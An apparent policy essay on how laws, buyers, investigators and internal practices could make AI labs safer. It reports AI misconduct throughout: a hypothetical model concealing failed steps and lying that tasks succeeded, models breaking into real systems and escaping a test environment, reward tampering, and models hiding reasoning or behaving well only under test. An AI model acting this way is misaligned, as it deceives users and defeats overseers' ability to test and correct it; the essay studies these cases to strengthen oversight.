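US law requires nuclear reactor owners to carry private insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if an accident at any American reactor costs more than the policy covers. A similar rule for AI would apply to every lab in the country and give each one a reason to care about its competitors' safety. But a large enough disaster would exceed the fund's limit.

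### Large buyers and the government

A large customer can refuse to buy from a lab without good safeguards, as the Air Force threatened to do with Microsoft. This threat should work better on AI labs than it did on Microsoft, because switching to another company's model takes far less work than leaving Windows. But customers mostly worry about harm to themselves, such as leaked data, and a bank has little commercial reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to make a weapon.

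Governments have a broad interest in safety and large budgets, so they could press labs through what they buy. The US federal testing centre has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI to examine models before release, according to CSIS. This testing is voluntary, but the government could make it a condition of federal contracts without waiting for Congress to regulate every model. Its December 2025 purchasing guidance instead focuses on whether language models are truthful and politically neutral.

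Government buyers can also push labs to weaken safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. A lab that expects this treatment has a reason to promise fewer restrictions than its rivals. For purchasing rules to promote safety, they would have to reward safeguards even when those safeguards inconvenience the agency buying the model.

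### Investigating accidents

When a plane crashes in the United States, an independent board investigates and publishes the cause. The board can't fine anyone, and people suing for damages can't use its report as evidence, which makes airlines and manufacturers more willing to cooperate. Its purpose is to prevent future crashes, including at other airlines.

AI developers have to report serious incidents, but there is no comparable investigator. RAISE gives them 72 hours to report, while the deadlines in SB 53 and the EU's code of practice depend on severity. In a report, the company tells a regulator what it believes happened. Anthropic wrote its own assessment of the British test that went wrong, and OpenAI described its own response to the incident involving Hugging Face. Both documents were useful, but neither company had to let an outsider examine all its records.

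The Cyber Safety Review Board showed the value of independent investigation when it got Microsoft to correct a false explanation of how hackers had obtained its key. But the government dismissed the board's members before they could examine the next breach, so the members of a similar board for AI would need fixed terms. They would also need a legal right to a lab's logs and models, and staff who can understand them. Even then, they might not find a cause as clear as a missing length check in ordinary software, because nobody can yet trace most of a model's behaviour to a particular mistake.

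An investigation hurts the reputation of the lab that had the accident, while careful labs learn the lessons without that harm. It therefore puts pressure on the right company, but only after an accident has happened, and only if people survive it.

### Outside researchers

Outsiders found many of Microsoft's worst flaws, including the one behind Slammer. They could install Windows on their own computers and attack it without asking permission. Most of the strongest AI models run only on their developers' computers, so labs can see what researchers are doing and close their accounts. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies for a "safe harbor", a promise not to ban or sue researchers who test models in good faith.

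Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy helps researchers who look for flaws that would let someone steal data from a chatbot. It is less clear whether the policy protects researchers who test whether the chatbot lies or gives dangerous advice, and it doesn't stop a company from suing. A legal right to test would have to cover those cases and keep a lab from closing a researcher's account just because the results were embarrassing.

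Publishing a flaw puts pressure on a lab to repair it, but may also help attackers. Microsoft and outside researchers dealt with this by agreeing to allow time for a patch before publication. An AI lab may need longer to repair a model, and the repair may only make the fault rarer, as the attempts to train away deception showed. Some tricks also work on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports one to a single lab leaves the others exposed. Offering a private reward for reports to one lab usually doesn't solve this, but a shared reporting system could warn all the labs.

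### Which labs bear the cost

| Pressure | Effect on a careless lab | Effect on a careful lab |
|---|---|---|
| Power to block releases | Loses the gain from releasing early | Pays for tests it mostly runs already |
| Liability | Pays for harm, up to what it owns | Pays less often |
| Compulsory insurance | Pays more if insurers can judge the risk | Pays less |
| Voluntary insurance | Can go without | Pays the premium |
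| Voluntary audits | Can choose a lenient auditor | Pays for a strict one |
| Safety conditions in contracts | Loses those customers | Gains them |
| Optional access for researchers | Can refuse it | Gets the bad publicity |

If a voluntary measure becomes compulsory, careful labs no longer bear its cost alone, but that may not be enough to make labs delay. Suppose an audit costs $1 billion. If only labs that delay pay for it, they earn 5 or 0 in the two-lab example instead of 6 or 1. If every lab must pay, releasing earns 9 or 3 and delaying still earns 5 or 0, so both labs release. The audit changes their decision only if failing it has a consequence, such as a blocked release or a lost contract.

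### Would rules do more harm than good?

Some critics worry that labs will produce documents instead of safer models. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, contrasts companies that ask how little they can do to avoid liability with those that try to prevent harm. Microsoft's history supports the worry. Its settlement over Passport called for outside certification every two years until 2022. Passport grew into Microsoft's consumer sign-in system, and in 2021, apparently while the settlement still applied, the company stopped replacing that system's keys. Certification did not prevent this mistake, which was one of those behind the 2023 breach.

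Paperwork can still expose a problem. Anthropic's own policy called for regular risk reports, which is how the public learned that the company's filters had been off for its contractors. Rules are more likely to work if a regulator also tests the model and checks that the safeguards are running, as government staff could under the SAFE AI Act.

Another concern is that large companies can afford compliance and new ones can't. Most of the American proposals try to avoid this by putting the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the June draft, notes that smaller developers would mainly have to publish reports and disclose serious incidents within 15 days. It also points out that Safe Superintelligence, a lab founded by former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, could escape the main duties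 because it has no revenue yet. A threshold based on computing power, which the EU uses, would catch such a lab more reliably.

Rules can also slow useful work, and this drawback is harder to dismiss. The kind of model that could help attackers has also found thousands of flaws in Microsoft's software, and a longer delay would have left those flaws open for longer. Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected organisations suggests a compromise, in which defenders get a dangerous model before the public does. Laws written in a crisis may also be less careful. Vykhrest calls Germany's law on illegal online speech excessively blunt and blames crisis-driven policymaking. SB 53 has applied for less than a year and requires little that large labs weren't already doing, so we can't yet tell from it how much a stricter law would slow them.

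## Which changes inside an AI lab would matter most?

The most important change would be a release review that can delay a launch, run by people who do not report to the product's managers. Without one, a lab can abandon any other safety practice as soon as it gets expensive. The table ranks this and six other practices, partly by judgement, because most of the evidence from AI labs dates from 2026 and comes from the labs themselves.

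| Rank | Practice | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Release review that can delay a launch | Decides what happens when safety and the launch date conflict |
| 2 | Risky functions off by default | Helps even if nobody has noticed the danger |
| 3 | Root-cause analysis after each failure | Can prevent a whole class of faults |
| 4 | Scheduled stops in capability work | Clear a backlog of problems, but the backlog can grow back |
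| 5 | Protected channels for raising concerns | Depend on whether the person who hears the concern can act |
| 6 | Safety training for all engineers | Trained people still make mistakes |
| 7 | Pay tied to safety results | Easy to game, and small compared with the value of shares |

### A fault found six weeks before launch

Suppose a lab plans to launch a new model in six weeks. A tester gives it 1,000 tasks in which one step is bound to fail, such as saving a file to a full disk. In 120 of them, the model conceals the error and tells the user that everything worked. The previous model did this in 30. The lab expects the new model to earn an extra $50 million a week. Retraining it would take five weeks, and retesting it another three.

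If the lab's reviewers can only advise, the head of safety might recommend a delay, and the head of product might instead propose adding a line to the model's standing instructions telling it to admit failures. With that line added, the model still conceals 7 errors in a quick test of 100 tasks. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 14 per cent, but the chief executive approves the launch. It goes ahead on time, and the lab loses nothing. The minutes record that the safety team reviewed the model and that the product team responded to its concerns, but they don't mention the recommended delay. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a week and 1 per cent of them contain such a failure, a 7 per cent rate means 7,000 concealed errors a week.

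Now suppose the review is binding. The head of release review reports to a committee of the board. Before testing began, the lab set a limit of 3 per cent for concealed errors, the previous model's rate. She blocks the launch and records the result, the limit and her name. The head of product proposes the same extra instruction. The review team tries it on 1,000 new tasks, finds 70 concealed errors and keeps the block. The head of product can appeal to the committee, but directors who overrule her must sign a written reason and send it to the lab's outside auditor. Instead of appealing, he decides to retrain the model. It passes eight weeks after the first test, so the lab launches two weeks late and loses $100 million.

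If the tester had found the fault only one week before launch, the same repair would have delayed the launch by seven weeks and cost $350 million. Acting on reviewers' findings therefore costs less when the reviewers start early.

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always tell users truthfully what it had done, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, even though its safety reviewers only advise and its leaders decide. An advisory review can work when leaders agree with it, so the power to block a release matters mainly when they disagree.

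Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users responded to the decision by promising to switch to Anthropic, and that the news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference. But OpenAI kept the underlying model for later versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so it probably lost weeks of sales rather than its whole investment.

### Reviewers who can say no

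A reviewer needs independence as well as the power to block a release. NASA has a separate team check software whose failure could endanger astronauts. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that this team has its own technical staff, managers and budget. If the head of product could cut the reviewers' budget or decide their promotions, the reviewers would have a reason to pass a model they had doubts about.

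The leading labs have parts of this. Anthropic's safety officer shares the final decision with the chief executive. According to *OpenAI independent safety board stop model releases*, an OpenAI board committee can stop releases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is no longer a member. But directors have other jobs and depend on staff for information, so they can't replace full-time reviewers.

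The evidence for binding review comes from other industries. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, the American regulator had let Boeing check its own work. The power to intervene is not enough on its own. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how the Swiss financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. They examined fifty older mechanisms of control, from football referees to bank supervision. Mechanisms that failed early are less likely to be on such a list, so the list can't show how often such mechanisms work.

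A binding review becomes a formality if the lab defines the grounds for blocking so narrowly that they never apply. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want labs to say publicly whether anyone has used the power to stop a model, or tested that power in front of an outsider. They don't want labs scored on the number of stops, because a careful lab may fix its problems before anyone has to block a launch. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

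The review should also cover training and internal use because, in the example, staff could still use the deceptive model for their own work during the delay. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a lab whose executive safety team can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit is complete. This could help in an emergency, but a team in a hurry would be tempted to describe any use as temporary so that it could start before the audit was done.

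### Risky functions off by default

The riskiest functions in an AI lab are often the ones that let a model act, such as accessing the internet, running code and using passwords. A lab with safe defaults keeps these off until somebody asks for them and explains why.

In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company that ran the test environment had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single defence, the setup of the test environment. It now asks everyone who tests its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to keep the models off the internet by default and to check this before each test. It also asks testers to tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no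 access. In the tests that led to the incidents, the models had been told they had no access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

Anthropic also blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has isolated its riskier research from the internet. These measures are too new to have much of a track record. The best evidence for them still comes from Microsoft, where a flaw in a function that was off by default could not harm most customers.

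Exceptions usually weaken such a rule over time. For example, a researcher might turn on internet access for one experiment, then move to another project and forget to turn it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest giving every agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. They cite a survey, paid for by a company that sells control tools, in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved.

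Defaults also have a technical limit, because a model that is good enough at hacking may find a way to restore internet access after a lab switches it off. An OpenAI model escaped from a sealed test environment through a vulnerability nobody knew about.

### Finding the cause

After each flaw, Microsoft asked which mistake had caused it and which tool should have caught it. A lab can ask similar questions about a model's flaws, although the cause is rarely a single line of code.

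Anthropic suspected that its models' reckless behaviour came partly from faulty training environments, which are sets of automatically marked practice tasks. In some of them, a model could earn a reward by cheating. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test environment and attacked other organisations' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward and to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy an automatic marker. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

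This is strong evidence that such environments can cause dangerous behaviour, because Anthropic compared the same model before and after the training. It is weaker evidence about how much harm these environments do in practice, when they are a small part of the training mix. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of the behaviour.

A lab that finds the cause of a problem early has less to undo. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from the earlier version. OpenAI responded much more slowly to a warning. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, its engineers saw some unauthorised internet traffic from its agents in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. By then the agents had broken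 into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

A lab should investigate near misses as well as accidents. OpenAI promises to look for the root cause of safety incidents but says it will write up the lessons only "if needed". A stricter rule would require the lab to write down the cause, name someone responsible for the repair and check later that the repair worked. Even then, people can dismiss the evidence. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes rejected correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in use.

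### Stopping capability work

Anthropic came closest to Microsoft's 2002 push in April 2026. Its teams were producing training environments faster than anyone could check them, so it froze all changes to the environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 per cent of them and put each of those back only after fixing it. In a wider effort that began the same month, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet set conditions before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

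Those conditions are better than a fixed end date because a team can't just wait out the pause. But the effort focused too little on tests, especially those run by other companies, so it did not prevent the July incidents. Anthropic then paused its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously seen no immediate need for such pauses as long as it followed its own safety rules.

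After its two-week pause in the summer, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again in September, when it disclosed that agents had entered government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

One pause may not be enough if the lab then returns to its old pace. Suppose a lab's teams create 50 training environments a day and its reviewers can check 40, so the backlog grows by 10 a day. If the teams create no new environments for 20 working days, the reviewers can clear 800 from the backlog. Once the teams resume at the old pace, the backlog grows by 800 again in 80 working days, or about four months. To prevent this, the lab has to review environments faster or create fewer of them each day.

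Anthropic and OpenAI both paused in response to problems, and neither company's account mentions a regular schedule. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called the pauses a good first step but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). A lab could set a limit in advance on its backlog of unfinished checks and pause whenever the backlog exceeds it. This would work better than pausing for a fixed month each year, because teams could finish risky work just before that month. An independent reviewer would still need to count the backlog, since a team could shrink it by calling unfinished checks complete.

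### Speaking up

On Toyota's production lines, any worker can pull a cord to stop work, and managers may not punish them for it. The first pull calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two can't solve the problem quickly. Most pulls cause little disruption, so workers don't need to be sure something is wrong before they pull the cord.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes something similar for a single national AI project. Any staff member who feared an imminent and extreme danger could start a short halt, while longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to convince the board that resuming was safe. An ordinary lab could adopt the same rule, so that one researcher could stop a training run for a day but not cancel it.

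The right to stop work does not help if the people who hold it persuade themselves that there is no danger. Everyone on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig had the authority to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, the crew got worrying results from a pressure test on the well, settled on a harmless explanation and carried on. The well blew out that evening, and 11 people died. A lab could reduce the risk of explaining away a worrying result by deciding before a test which results will stop the work.

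Staff also need a way to raise less urgent concerns. The lab in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* has an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its rules, and California's SB 53 requires protection for employees who raise safety concerns. Anonymity offers little protection when only five people know about a test result, so protection from dismissal probably matters more. Reports can also be ignored. Andrew Harris reported a serious danger to several teams at Microsoft, and nobody acted on it. A report should therefore go to someone who can delay a launch and must answer in writing by a deadline.

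Outsiders can't easily tell whether a lab's staff feel free to speak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their published policies, and 8 of them got 10 per cent or less for risk culture. The companies' commitments to letting staff speak up varied widely, with Anthropic's and G42's among the strongest. But a company with a good policy may still have frightened employees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine the culture itself, including whether people look for hidden weaknesses before an accident. Auditors could do this by interviewing junior staff and tracing what happened to a few old complaints.

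### Training and a small central team

Microsoft trained thousands of engineers because a few specialists could not check all of Windows. AI labs have the same problem, since many teams create the tasks, rewards and tests that shape a model. Anthropic has already committed to regular mandatory training in information security. A broader course could teach engineers how models have cheated in past training runs.

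A mistake Anthropic repeated suggests that staff training is not enough. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. If a lab rewards or punishes that reasoning while training a model, the model may learn to hide what it is doing. Anthropic tries not to do this but has done it by accident several times. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* speculates that many teams could each make the mistake and that nobody was directly responsible for preventing it.

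Anthropic's engineers presumably knew that the mistake was dangerous, so another lecture would probably have achieved little. The company has since required every environment to follow a common specification and added technical protections against the mistake. A small central team could do this work well by writing the specification, automating the check and rejecting any environment that fails, while other teams fix their own. Staff training becomes a formality when the lab counts only who has finished the course. The lab would learn more by planting a known fault in a training environment and seeing who notices.

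### Pay

In 2024, Microsoft tied part of its executives' bonuses to security. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions pay in its account of the changes it made in the summer of 2026.

The oil industry's experience with safety metrics is discouraging. Transocean owned Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig that exploded in 2010, and nine of the 11 people killed were its employees. In 2011 the company told shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety, and it paid its executives part of their safety bonuses. The company had scored well on the bonus formula, which relied on how often incidents happened and how severe they could have been. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families. Investigators of a 2005 explosion that killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery found that BP's managers had similarly taken a low rate of personal injuries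 as a sign that the whole plant was safe.

These two notorious cases don't prove that safety bonuses always fail. But a lab would face the same difficulty, because its worst accidents are rare and a bonus has to depend on something that happens every year. If the lab paid bonuses for low numbers of reported incidents, managers would have a reason to discourage reports.

A safety bonus may also be too small to matter. Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars. If an executive owns $100 million in shares and a delayed launch would cut the share price by 5 per cent, a $1 million bonus would not make up for the $5 million loss. A lab could instead make executives wait several years for some of their shares, and take those shares back from anyone who had hidden a problem or overruled a reviewer without giving a reason.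 It could also promote engineers who find serious faults, which would address the complaint from former Microsoft staff that only new features led to promotion.

### Can leaders ignore all of this?

A lab's leaders can change any rule they made. In 2024, OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that this triggered no accountability mechanism. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its promise to delay dangerous models.

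An internal rule can still make an override slower and easier to see. A lab could delay any change to its release rules by six months, so that leaders could not change them to get a model already under review approved. It could also require leaders to report every override to an outsider, as in the example. Leaders could then no longer overrule a warning quietly, but only a law or a contract that lets an outsider block the release could stop them from doing it openly.

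Gaming the test is harder to prevent. In the example, the product team could train the model on tasks with full disks until it passed, even though the model still concealed other errors. The reviewers should keep their tasks secret, write new ones for each test and ask what caused the deception. A strict measure can also discourage useful work. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They would judge a decision by the evidence available at the time rather than its outcome.

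Reviewers might also delay a launch too long, because they get the blame if it goes badly but lose nothing if it is late. The lab can limit this by giving them a short list of grounds for blocking and a deadline for each test. The right to appeal lets the product team argue that a fault is harmless and should not cause a delay that costs $100 million.

The most serious difficulty is a model that behaves well only during tests. It would pass a binding review, and the lab would then trust it more. This is one reason to rank safe defaults second, since a model without access to the internet or passwords can do less harm even when reviewers misjudge it.
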